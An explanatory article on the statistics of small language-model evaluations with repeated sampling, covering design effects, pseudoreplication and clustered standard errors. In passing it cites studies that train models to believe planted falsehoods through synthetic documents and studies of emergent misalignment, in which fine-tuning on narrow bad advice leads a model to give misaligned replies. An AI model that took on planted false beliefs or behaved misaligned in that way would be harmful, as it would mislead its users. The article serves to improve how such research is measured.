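# Facts, repeated answers and sample size in small evaluations of language models

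## What does a small repeated-sampling evaluation measure?

An evaluation of a language model consists of a set of questions and a rule for scoring the replies, and its result is usually the average score. Evaluations of what a model knows, or of what somebody has trained it to believe, are often small because good questions take work to write and check. Where researchers plant a belief by training, each new fact may also need its own training run. So researchers may cover only twenty or thirty facts and ask the model about each one several times. The extra answers take little effort to collect, but how useful they are depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

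A *fact* here is one proposition on which an evaluator tests the model, together with a question and a scoring rule. An *answer* is one sampled response to that question, scored 1 if correct and 0 if not. The *fact rate* is the probability that the model answers correctly when the model version, wording, sampling settings and grader are held fixed. It can't be observed directly, only estimated. If a model answers a question correctly in six tries out of eight, the estimate is 75%, but eight more tries might well give five or seven correct answers. The *mean score*, averaged over all the facts, likewise estimates the mean fact rate. The quantity an evaluation is meant to estimate is called its *estimand*. This could be the mean fact rate over the listed facts or over a wider population of similar facts, and the choice changes the error bar.

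### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks the next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens. A token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring token is picked 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. Its probability approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards zero. A different token early in the response can lead to a different final answer.

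In practice, repeated answers can still vary at temperature zero. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the same prompt can produce different tokens when a server handles it alone and when it handles it together with other requests. The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition matters: in ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests that arrive together into batches of varying size, and the graphics chip splits up its sums differently for different sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports an explanation from Horace He and collaborators at the company Thinking Machines Lab that the arithmetic may be repeatable for any given batch, but answers vary because a request can land in a different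 batch each time.

The discrepancy is usually harmless because the most likely token stays the same. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can swap their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that these small shifts in token probabilities also matter above temperature zero, where they add to the ordinary randomness of sampling.

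Grading also adds some variation. In many of these studies a second language model grades the answers, and a different grader would sometimes give a different result. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared graders built on two different models and found 98.2% agreement, so variation from grading looks minor for short factual answers with a single right response. It could be much larger for vaguer questions.

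### The data as a table

The results of such an evaluation fit in a table with *n* rows, one for each fact, and *K* columns, one for each answer. In an invented evaluation with a mean fact rate of 60%, the evaluator samples three answers for each of 20 facts, so *n* = 20, *K* = 3 and there are 60 answers in all. The model might always get nine facts right, never get five right, and sometimes get the other six right, with rates of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A few rows might look like this.

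| Fact | Fact rate (hidden from the evaluator) | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 11 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 13 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Fact 10 looks the same as fact 1, and fact 13 looks the same as fact 16. Neither result is unusual, since a fact with a rate of 0.8 yields three correct answers out of three 51% of the time, and a fact with a rate of 0.4 yields none 22% of the time. Three answers are therefore a poor guide to any single fact. Researchers who want to classify individual facts sample many more answers. *When to Trust Context* (2025) samples 32 per question and sorts the questions into four classes, from "highly known" (at least 85% correct) to "unknown" (none correct). Even with 32 answers, a fact with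 a true rate of 2% would come out as "unknown" about half the time.

The mean over facts is easier to estimate, and the precision of the estimate depends on two variances. The *between-fact variance* is the average squared distance of the fact rates from their mean. In the example it is 0.18, and most of that comes from the facts at 0 and 1. The *within-fact variance* is the variance of single answers around their own fact's rate, averaged over facts. For a fact with rate *p* it equals *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for the fourteen facts that the model always or never gets right, 0.16 for a rate of 0.8 or 0.2, and 0.24 for a rate of 0.4. The average over all 20 facts is 0.06. The two variances add up to 0.24, which is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer to a fact picked at random (0.6 × 0.4). So three quarters of the variance in this example comes from which fact the evaluator asks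 about, and one quarter from random variation between answers about the same fact.

The same split appears in the literature under other names. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes each score as the question's mean score plus a random part that averages to zero. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates "data noise", which comes from sampling the questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question.

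The proportions are assumed, and they affect a good deal how much repeated answers help. In Miller's illustration, the question rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a between-question variance of 1/12 and an average within-question variance of 1/6. Two thirds of the variance therefore comes from chance variation among answers to the same question. In the invented example, the model mostly either has a fact or lacks it, so repeated answers reduce the variance less than in Miller's.

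Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the within-fact variance, unless temperature zero is itself the object of study, and the example shows why. Suppose all 20 questions are true-or-false and the model answers each with a single token. At temperature zero, every rate above one half becomes 1 and every rate below it becomes 0, so the two facts at 0.8 become certain successes and the four at 0.4 and 0.2 become certain failures. This removes the within-fact variance, but it also moves the mean from 60% to 55% and raises the between-fact variance from 0.18 to about 0.25. The evaluation is more repeatable, but it measures a different quantity. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, doesn't change the expected score, but Wang calls both remedies brittle because they work only on the exact same model.

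### What real evaluations look like

Calderon and colleagues built a large evaluation of this kind, WikiProfile, which has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each, such as which bassist helped to form the band Love and Money. They put every question to 13 models and sampled eight responses at temperature 1. A question's "grade" is the share of responses that were correct, leaving out the few that the marker could not classify. It is an observed rate, like those in the last column of the table above. The researchers count a fact as known only if the grade exceeds one half on each of four questions about it, two of which are reversed (which band did this bassist help to form?).

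Studies of implanted beliefs are much smaller. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that presented a falsehood as true, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and then tested whether the models acted on it. They did this for 24 false facts, usually one per trained model. In such studies, an answer that follows the falsehood scores 1, so "correct" has to mean whatever the scoring rule rewards.

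To avoid the separate training runs, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. One of their tests uses 25 facts that were absent from training, with eight attempts at each, so *n* = 25 and *K* = 8. The user asks the model what it knows about the claim and whether the claim is accurate, then objects twice that reliable sources contradict it. An attempt succeeds only if the model asserts the false fact at the start and still asserts it after both objections. The published rate is the share of all 200 attempts that succeed. An evaluation can also have many answers but very few items. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, include a test that puts a model into a single office scenario 100 times and counts the runs that a classifier flags as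 misaligned. Here *n* = 1 and *K* = 100, although the item is a scenario and not a fact.

Papers use the letter N for different things. Miller and Wang use it for the number of questions and *K* for the number of repeats. Calderon and colleagues use *n* for the number of responses to a question, and *When to Trust Context* uses N = 32 for the same thing. Here *n* is the number of facts and *K* is the number of answers per fact, so a paper that reports "N=3" and means three answers to each question has *K* = 3.

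Some evaluation software calls repeated runs "epochs". The documentation of vitals, a tidyverse package for the programming language R, shows an evaluation on R coding problems with `epochs = 3`, which runs every problem three times. The resulting table has 225 rows, one for each combination of 25 problems, three models and three epochs. The documentation uses "samples" to mean problems but gives their number as 75, which counts each problem once per model. The first rows of results, for Claude 4 Sonnet, happen to show the same pattern as the invented table. The model fails one problem in all three epochs, solves the next in all three, and on another scores "partially correct" twice and "correct" once.

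### What an error bar claims

If somebody reran the invented evaluation with a fresh set of 20 facts, the mean score would come out a little different. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of the mean score over imagined repetitions like this, which is roughly how far the mean score typically falls from the true mean. It is easy to confuse with the standard deviation across facts, which measures how much the fact rates differ from one another and is 0.42 (the square root of 0.18) in the example. Adding more facts of the same kind would shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation across facts. Slocum and colleagues draw error bars that show the standard deviation across their 24 facts. The standard error of a mean over 24 facts is that standard deviation divided by √24, so a reader who mistook the bars for standard errors would think the averages nearly five times less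 certain than they are.

With one answer per fact, Miller's formula for the standard error of right-or-wrong scores is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the mean score and *n* is the number of facts. For a score of 60% on 20 facts, this is √(0.24/20), or about 11 percentage points. A *95% interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly 39% to 81% in this example. The 1.96 relies on a theorem about large numbers of questions, so the interval may be inaccurate with only 20.

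The "95%" describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If many evaluators each ran such an evaluation and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true mean. The share that actually do is the procedure's *coverage*, which can be well below 95%. A procedure that underestimates the standard error produces intervals that are too narrow and miss the true mean too often.

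Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model's score changed after some training. The *false-positive rate* is how often the test indicates a change when there was none, and researchers conventionally aim for 5%. This rate is closely linked to coverage. If the test counts a change whenever the interval for the change excludes zero, and that interval covers the truth only 80% of the time when nothing has changed, the false-positive rate is 20%. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a change of a stated size when the change is real, and the usual target is 80%. An evaluation can have the intended false-positive rate and still have very little power, which is common when it uses few facts.

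Sutradhar and Roger trained models on 1, 10, 100 or 500 synthetic documents per fact and tested each model on 80 unfamiliar facts, sampling eight responses to each. The share of responses that followed the false fact without citing the prompt was 28% with 100 documents and 32% with 500, and they concluded that adding documents beyond about 100 doesn't help. Whether we can tell if the four-point difference is noise or a modest real gain depends on how much information the test provides, and each model's 640 answers cover only 80 facts.

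## Why is the fact, and not each answer, the independent unit?

The 640 answers that Sutradhar and Roger collected from each model would be 640 separate pieces of evidence if no answer helped predict another. Two answers about the same fact rarely meet that condition. In the invented evaluation, if the evaluator picks one of the 20 facts at random and asks the model about it once, the answer is correct with probability 0.60. If the evaluator asks about the same fact again, the probability that both answers are correct is the average of the squared fact rates, which is 0.54. The second answer is therefore correct with probability 0.54/0.60, or 90%, after a correct first answer, and 0.06/0.40, or 15%, after a wrong one.

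If the first answer had been about a different fact, drawn separately, the probability would have stayed at 60%. The *independent unit* of a claim is the thing we draw separately, or assign separately to a treatment, to get independent information. For a claim about what a model knows in general, that unit is normally the fact.

### The variance of the mean score

*B* is the between-fact variance, 0.18 in the example, and *W* is the within-fact variance, 0.06. The calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that the evaluator draws the facts separately from a larger population, so that drawing one doesn't make another more likely (twenty facts about the same battle would break this). The second is that, for any given fact, the model's answers are independent of one another.

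For a single fact with rate *p*, each answer has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *K* independent answers also has mean *p*, but its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

Next, let the choice of fact vary as well. By the law of total variance, the variance of the average score is the variance of its conditional mean plus the average of its conditional variance, where both are conditional on which fact was drawn. The conditional mean is *p*, which has variance *B* across facts. The conditional variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*, which averages *W*/*K* across facts. So the average score on a randomly drawn fact has variance *B* + *W*/*K*.

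The mean score is the average of *n* of these fact averages. They are independent because the evaluator drew the facts separately, so the last step is to divide by *n*:

variance of the mean score = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

Miller reaches the same expression in different notation. Sampling more facts reduces both terms, while sampling more answers per fact reduces only the second, leaving *B*/*n* unchanged. In the example, the variance is (0.18 + 0.06/3)/20 = 0.20/20 = 0.010, and the standard error is its square root, 0.100, or 10 percentage points.

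An evaluator can use this result without knowing *B* or *W*. The 20 fact averages have variance *B* + *W*/*K*, so their standard deviation divided by √20 estimates the same standard error. Miller recommends this calculation.

### What 60 answers are worth

Ignoring the grouping means treating all 60 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/60) = 0.063. This would be correct for an evaluation with one question on each of 60 separately drawn facts. An interval computed this way is a *pooled interval*, and here it is too narrow.

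The *design effect* is the correct variance divided by the pooled one:

[(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*] ÷ [(*B* + *W*)/(*nK*)] = (*KB* + *W*)/(*B* + *W*) = 1 + (*K* − 1) × *B*/(*B* + *W*)

The fraction at the end, *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between two answers to the same fact. Each answer has variance *B* + *W*, and the two answers have covariance *B* because they share only the fact rate. In the example, the correlation is 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, which is also the difference between the 90% and the 15% above. For right-or-wrong scores, the correlation and this difference are always equal.

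With three answers per fact, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5. Dividing the 60 answers by 2.5 gives an *effective sample size* of 24. The 60 answers give about as precise an estimate of the mean as 24 answers to 24 different facts would. As *K* grows, the effective sample size approaches an upper limit of *n* divided by the intraclass correlation, about 27 here.

The pooled interval extends 1.96 × 0.063 = 0.124 on either side of the score. The true standard error is 0.100, so that is only 1.24 standard errors, and a normally distributed estimate falls within that distance of the true value about 78% of the time. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses the true value about 22% of the time, and a test based on it would have that false positive rate instead of 5%.

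Miller calls the pooled standard error "inconsistent", which in statistics means that it doesn't settle on the right value however much data there is. With 2,000 facts and three answers each, both standard errors would be a tenth as large, but the pooled one would still be too small by the same factor of √2.5, or 1.58. Sampling more answers per fact makes the pooled interval less likely to cover the truth. In the example, it would do so 57% of the time with eight answers per fact and 25% of the time with fifty.

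If the answers in Sutradhar and Roger's test were as closely correlated as these invented ones, each model's 640 answers would give only as much information as about 102 independent answers. The standard error of a score near 30% would then be 4.5 points instead of 1.8. With either standard error, their four-point difference between 100 and 500 documents is weak evidence of a real difference, because the standard error of a difference between two separately sampled scores is √2 times as large as that of a single score. Comparing the models fact by fact could detect smaller differences.

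Treating prompts rather than replies as the independent unit can make an interval much wider. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on narrow bad advice and used a second model to judge whether its replies to unrelated questions were misaligned. The second model judged 27.7% of 2,100 replies to be misaligned, across three training runs and 83 prompts. Because replies to the same prompt are correlated, Nadaf takes the prompt as the unit of inference and gives a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the replies as independent would give roughly 25.8% to 29.6%. By this comparison, the 2,100 replies give about as much precision as 170 independent ones. The comparison is rough because some prompts received many more replies than others and the training runs may also differ.

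### How other fields came to the same rule

Psychologists ran into this problem in experiments on words. In a typical experiment, a few dozen participants respond to a few dozen nouns and a few dozen verbs to test whether people process the two kinds differently. For a long time, researchers treated the participants as a sample from a population but the words as a "fixed effect", a factor whose tested values are the only ones the conclusion is about. A difference between nouns and verbs could then come from the particular words on the list. According to Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), work by Coleman in 1964 prompted the paper that made the point famous, Herbert Clark's 1973 critique of the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy".

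In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a guide to his own research, Clark describes the resulting statistical claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Baayen and colleagues add that language materials must usually count as a sample because there are too many possible words and sentences to list. Most populations of facts are also too large to list.

How exaggerated the claims could be depended on how much the items differed. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure the false-positive rates of several tests. One standard test averages over the items (here, words) and treats only the participants as a sample, and another does the reverse. In extreme cases both exceeded the desired false-positive rate by a factor of at least ten, so a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would give them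 at least half the time. Tests that treat both participants and items as samples were too conservative when the items hardly differed. In an example from Schuurman's seminar slides (2011), an effect was significant with only the participants as a sample, marginal with only the items, and far from significant with both (p = 0.195).

*Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) gave this mistake the name it has in ecology, *pseudoreplication*. In one of its examples, an ecologist wants to know how fast maple leaves rot at different depths on a lake bed. The ecologist fills sixteen nylon bags with leaves, puts eight at a single spot one metre deep and eight at a single spot ten metres deep, and weighs what is left after a month. A significance test on the sixteen bags is legitimate, but a significant result is evidence only of a difference between the two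 spots. Two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. To compare the depths, the ecologist has to spread the bags over several locations at each depth.

Hurlbert treats the locations as the experimental units and the bags as measuring instruments. A fact corresponds to a location and an answer to a bag. His eight bags could go one each to eight locations, two each to four, or four each to two, which is the choice between *n* and *K* for a fixed number of answers. He notes that researchers can replicate at many levels, most of them optional, but that a significance test normally requires replication at the level of the experimental unit. A test with one office scenario and 100 runs, like Jose and Stastny's, is like putting all the bags at one spot on the lake bed. It can give a precise rate for that scenario but cannot show how much scenarios vary.

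Hurlbert found the error in 27% of 176 experimental studies published since 1960. Heffner, Butler and Reilly (1996), in *Pseudoreplication Revisited*, reported that 101 of those studies used inferential statistics and that 48% of the 101 contained the error. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, listed three common varieties, which he had named simple, temporal and sacrificial. The pooled interval is an example of the sacrificial variety, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes as pooling repeated measurements of one unit as though they were independent replicates. The evaluator of 20 facts has 20 real replicates but obscures them by pooling the answers. Hurlbert's term attracted both users and critics, and he was still defending it two decades after the first paper. He also pointed out that some experiments without replicated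 treatments allow a valid test.

Survey researchers interview several people in one neighbourhood because it is cheaper than travelling to a new neighbourhood for each interview, but neighbours resemble one another. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the resulting loss of precision as the design effect, which Didenko and colleagues give as 1 + *ρ*(*n̄* − 1), where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation and *n̄* is the average number of interviews per group. If each group is a fact and every fact has the same number of answers, this is the formula derived above.

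Miller applied the idea to language models, with questions in place of neighbourhoods, and others have adopted it. Didenko and colleagues, who measure the cultural values expressed in the choices of twenty models, use the scenario as their unit of analysis. The practice isn't universal. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for confidence intervals that account for variation between answers but not between questions.

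### If the answers are independent once the fact is given, why not count them all?

A good objection to all this is that the first answer doesn't influence the second. The software makes a fresh random draw for every answer, and the model has no memory of its earlier attempts. The 90% and 15% at the start arose only because the observer didn't know how hard the chosen fact was. Somebody who knew the fact rate would learn nothing more from the first answer. On this view, the correlation reflects the observer's ignorance, and a rule that turns 60 independent draws into 24 discards good data.

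The premise is correct, and the derivation above relies on it, since it is what allows the division of *W* by *K*. What follows from it depends on the estimand. If the claim is about these 20 facts and no others, the fact rates are 20 fixed numbers and so is their mean. The evaluator is uncertain about it only because each rate comes from a few random answers. Adding up the variances of the 20 fact averages and dividing by 20² gives

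variance of the mean score, for this list = *W* / (*nK*)

which is 0.06/60 = 0.001, for a standard error of 0.032. The between-fact variance has dropped out completely. Every answer counts in full, and doubling *K* helps exactly as much as doubling *n* would on a list of equally variable facts. For a claim of this kind, the objection succeeds.

The pooled interval, which is too narrow for a claim about the population of facts, is too wide for a claim about a fixed list of them. The pooled calculation uses the variance of all 60 answers around the overall mean of 0.6, which includes the differences between facts. On a fixed list those differences aren't error, because a fact that the model never gets right adds the same zero to the mean every time.

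| Calculation | Variance of the mean score | Standard error | 95% interval around 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 20 facts only | *W*/(*nK*) = 0.001 | 3.2 points | 54% to 66% |
| Pooled, as if there were 60 different facts | (*B* + *W*)/(*nK*) = 0.004 | 6.3 points | 48% to 72% |
| Facts of this kind | (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n* = 0.010 | 10.0 points | 40% to 80% |

For a claim about facts of this kind, the objection fails because independence given the fact doesn't account for which facts the evaluator happened to get. This is easiest to see when the answers don't vary. Suppose the model runs at temperature zero on hardware that makes it perfectly repeatable, and gets 11 of the 20 facts right. If an evaluator asks each question 1,000 times and pools the 20,000 answers, the interval is 55% plus or minus 0.7 points. But the last 19,980 answers are copies of the first 20. A single pass had already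 settled the score on this list, and the copies add no information about other facts.

Wang gives a similar example in which two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and neither ever changes an answer. The second model is certainly better by two questions on that list. But if each model has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, the number correct out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, and we should expect luck in the choice of questions to produce a gap of two or more.

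Hurlbert's eight leaf bags at one spot also fit this reading, because they were adequate evidence for a claim about that spot. He defines pseudoreplication by the combination of design, analysis and hypothesis, so the same data can be sound evidence for one claim and pseudoreplicated for another. Didenko and colleagues cite a paper by Abadie and others for a similar point, that whether to adjust for clustering depends on how the researcher sampled the units and assigned treatments, and not on correlation within clusters alone.

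### A complete list and a sample of many

The difference matters most when a decision depends on the score. Suppose a licensing body publishes a syllabus of exactly 20 safety facts, each with its exam question, and an evaluator wants to know whether a model's average rate on the syllabus is above 50%. The evaluator has asked about every fact in the syllabus, so the choice of facts adds no uncertainty. The first row of the table therefore applies, and its interval of 54% to 66% excludes 50%. The pooled interval starts at 48%, so using it would have left the question open unnecessarily. Wang gives a driving knowledge test with published questions as a case where only the variation between answers matters. The same is true of specific open problems in mathematics, such as P versus NP, where a solution would be no less important because it covered only one problem.

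Now suppose the same 20 facts, with the same 60 answers, are a selection from the thousands that a competent worker in the trade should know, and the claim is that the model knows more than half of those thousands. The third row applies, and the interval runs from 40% to 80%, so the claim may well be true but the data don't establish it. The pooled interval would mislead in the other direction here, because it would exclude a population mean of 45%, for instance, which the correct interval includes.

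There are cases in between. If the syllabus has *M* facts and the evaluator draws *n* of them at random, the variance is close to

(1 − *n*/*M*) × *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

When the evaluator tests the whole syllabus, *n*/*M* is 1 and the between-fact term disappears. When *M* is very large compared with *n*, the formula reduces to the population formula. In the example, testing 20 of 40 facts gives a standard error of a little over 7 points. The two readings are therefore extreme cases, and where an evaluation falls between them depends on what share of the facts of interest the evaluator has tested.

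A fixed-list claim still needs a reasonably good estimate of *W*. Evaluators often run the whole evaluation three times and report the standard deviation of the three overall scores. In the example, overall scores from repeated runs on the same list have a standard deviation of √(0.06/20), or 5.5 points. That is the figure for a single run, and the standard deviation of the average of three runs is smaller by a factor of √3. Three scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Wang recommends computing the variance among the answers to each question and averaging over questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions. Both methods need at least two answers per fact, since a single right-or-wrong answer gives no information about how much the next one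 would differ.

Most evaluations of planted beliefs need to treat their facts as a sample from a larger population. Sutradhar and Roger used 80 facts in the test with 640 answers per model and 25 in another, and Slocum and colleagues used 24. Both groups wanted to learn about a training method, not about a particular fact such as the oven temperature for cakes. The number of facts therefore limits how far their results generalise, however many times the researchers ask about each one.

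### When somebody picked the facts by hand

The population reading assumes that the questions were drawn at random from a super-population that Miller describes as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". This is rarely literally true. In practice, a researcher thinks of 20 facts, or asks a language model to suggest some, and keeps the ones that look suitable. One could therefore object that there was no random draw, and that the interval of 40% to 80% doesn't estimate anything.

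Koplenig (2019) explains why the random draw matters, using flowers sampled in a rainforest. A random sample might happen to contain too many red flowers with four petals. Statistical inference quantifies how probable such an accident is, but it can't account for a collector who likes red flowers. For hand-picked facts, the population interval assumes that the picking was as good as random, meaning that the model is no more likely to get the chosen facts right, or wrong, than the facts the researcher might have chosen instead. If that is false, the mean score is biased, and neither more answers nor more facts picked in the same way will reveal the bias.

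The bias can be large. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues (2025), who discovered the kind of broad misalignment that Nadaf studies, reported misaligned answers on 20% of samples for eight selected questions but only 6% for a pre-registered set of 48. In the invented evaluation, replacing three of the five facts that the model never gets right with three that it always gets right would raise the mean from 60% to 75%. If all fact rates were nearly equal, the choice of facts would hardly affect the mean, so the assumption matters most when *B* is large and the population interval is wide.

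Choosing facts deliberately can also make the interval too wide. A researcher who includes easy and hard facts from every topic may get a list that represents the population better than a random draw would, but the formula still calculates the interval from the full spread between facts. Psychologists had a related argument about Clark's paper. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, acknowledged that it had changed how a generation analysed data but thought that researchers had misunderstood it. In Schuurman's summary, they argued that experimenters often don't sample items randomly and independently. They match the items across conditions, or rotate them so that each appears in every condition, and this removes much of the bias that Clark had worried about. The argument works well for differences between conditions, where the difficulty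 of an item can cancel out, but it helps little with a single mean score, because there is no second condition to subtract.

The assumption that the facts are a random sample is easier to defend for a narrowly defined population. Twenty facts that one person wrote in an afternoon can't represent all facts about the world. It is much more reasonable to treat them as a sample of the facts that the same person would have written by the same procedure, provided that they fixed the procedure in advance and didn't add or drop facts after seeing the model's answers. If the evaluator draws the 20 facts at random from a longer list, the assumption is true for that list. An evaluator who can't describe any such procedure can still report 60% with an interval of 54% to 66%, as long as the claim is explicitly limited to those 20 facts.

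## When should facts be grouped, or another unit used?

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each fact separately. But evaluators often write several questions from each of a few encyclopaedia articles, or fill one question template with different names, so they draw facts in groups. Comparisons of training methods raise a related problem, because the evaluator may test every fact on the same trained model.

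A *cluster* is a group of observations that share a source of variation, such as four questions from one article. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the right unit depends on how the researcher sampled the items and assigned treatments to them. If the researcher samples whole clusters, or gives every item in a cluster the same treatment, the cluster is the unit. If the researcher samples items and assigns treatments to them one at a time, the item is the unit, even when items in the same cluster have similar outcomes.

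Suppose an evaluator draws 20 facts at random from a list of 2,000, and four of them are about chemistry. The fact is still the unit, even if the model does well on all four, because drawing one chemistry fact didn't make the others more likely. If the evaluator had drawn chemistry as one of five topics and then written four facts on each, the topic would be the unit, because a new draw would replace all four chemistry facts together.

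Whether to group facts can't be decided by checking whether outcomes are correlated within clusters, or by computing the standard error both ways and keeping the larger. An earlier draft of the paper (2017) gives a simulation with ten million units in 100 clusters, where a treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the rest, so the average effect is zero. The simulation assigned the treatment to each unit separately and sampled 1% of the units at random. In one such sample, the standard error was 0.004 without grouping and 0.100 with it, although the treatment and the residuals each had a within-cluster correlation of only 0.001. Over 10,000 samples, the ungrouped intervals had accurate coverage and the grouped ones were far too wide.

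The smaller standard error is correct here because the sample includes all 100 clusters of interest. If the 100 were a small random sample from many thousands of clusters, the same data would need the larger standard error. Abadie and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the sample which case applies, so they have to know how the sampling was done. A complete syllabus differs from a sample of facts in the same way.

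### Facts from the same article or template

Suppose the 20 facts in the invented evaluation come from five articles drawn at random, with four facts from each. Miller derives a *clustered standard error* for this situation:

standard error = (1/*n*) × √[ Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i in c</sub> (*s*<sub>i</sub> − *s̄*) )² ]

Here *s*<sub>i</sub> is the average score on fact *i*, *s̄* is the mean score, and *c* runs over the articles. For each article, the evaluator adds up the deviations of its facts from the mean and squares the total. If an article's four facts score 1, 1, 1 and 0.67 and the mean is 0.6, the deviations add up to 1.27, and the square is 1.60. Squaring each deviation before adding would give 0.48. If the facts score 1, 0, 1 and 0.33, the deviations nearly cancel, so the squared total is close to zero, while the separate squares add up to 0.75. When facts from the same article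 tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations add up more often than they cancel, and the standard error rises.

Suppose that one third of the between-fact variance, 0.06 out of 0.18, is variance between articles. The variance of the mean score is then

0.06/5 + 0.12/20 + 0.06/60 = 0.019

and the standard error is 13.8 points instead of 10.0. The 60 answers now give as much information as about 13 independent ones. (This is the design effect again, with facts grouped in articles instead of answers grouped in facts.) Writing more questions from the same five articles helps only a little, because the first term stays at 0.012 and the standard error can't fall below 11 points. Five articles are also too few for the formula to estimate the standard error reliably, so a small evaluation needs a further correction.

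Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks using Anthropic's models. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests with several questions about each passage, and MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages. The last column, calculated from Miller's figures, is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered standard error ÷ ordinary one | Equivalent number of independent questions |
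|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H loses little precision to clustering, partly because it has only about three questions per passage, compared with sixteen for DROP. Questions on the same passage also seem to be less alike in RACE-H. If all clusters in a benchmark were the same size, these ratios would imply a correlation of about 0.1 between two questions on the same RACE-H passage and about 0.5 for DROP. An evaluator who writes several facts per article therefore can't assume a standard correction. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions. To compare two models on the same questions, the evaluator can apply the formula to the difference between their scores on each question.

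Grouping can change a study's conclusion. Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, tested an AI agent that answers business questions by querying a database. On 80 tasks, the agent, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 23.7 percentage points higher than a directly prompted 32-billion-parameter model, with an interval from 11.2 to 37.5. Lee computed this interval with a *bootstrap*, which resamples the data many times, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. Drawing tasks one at a time treats the task as the unit.

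However, the tasks came from families of similar templates, and each family went as a whole into the development, validation or test set, so the family is the unit under Abadie and colleagues' rule. All 16 ambiguous questions in the test set came from just two families. When Lee resampled families, the interval widened to include zero, as did the interval for a comparison with a second baseline. Lee concludes that the direction of the effect is better supported than its size, but this seems too strong, since an interval that includes zero leaves the direction uncertain too.

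The conclusion of another study, *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), held up. Four models each wrote a research proposal in response to each of 200 sets of related papers, which gave six pairs of proposals per set and 1,200 pairs in total. A fifth model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers counted the two judgments as one observation because counting them separately would double the apparent sample size. The six pairs in a set aren't independent either, because they reuse the same four proposals, and one unusually good proposal affects three pairs.

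When Wang and colleagues resampled the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs, the intervals became 11% to 27% wider, but the ranking of the models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples. The two closest models were 0.52 apart on the scale of estimated strength, and each original interval extended only about 0.13 on either side, so the extra width did not change the order. In Lee's study, resampling by family widened the lower half of the interval by a factor of at least about 1.9, which was enough for it to reach zero.

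### Different wordings of one fact

An evaluator might ask about each fact in three different wordings instead of asking the same question three times. The three wordings should count as one unit, because they test the same fact and a model that lacks it will tend to fail all three. Twenty facts in three wordings each are still 20 units, and the evaluator should average each fact's scores over its wordings before computing the standard error.

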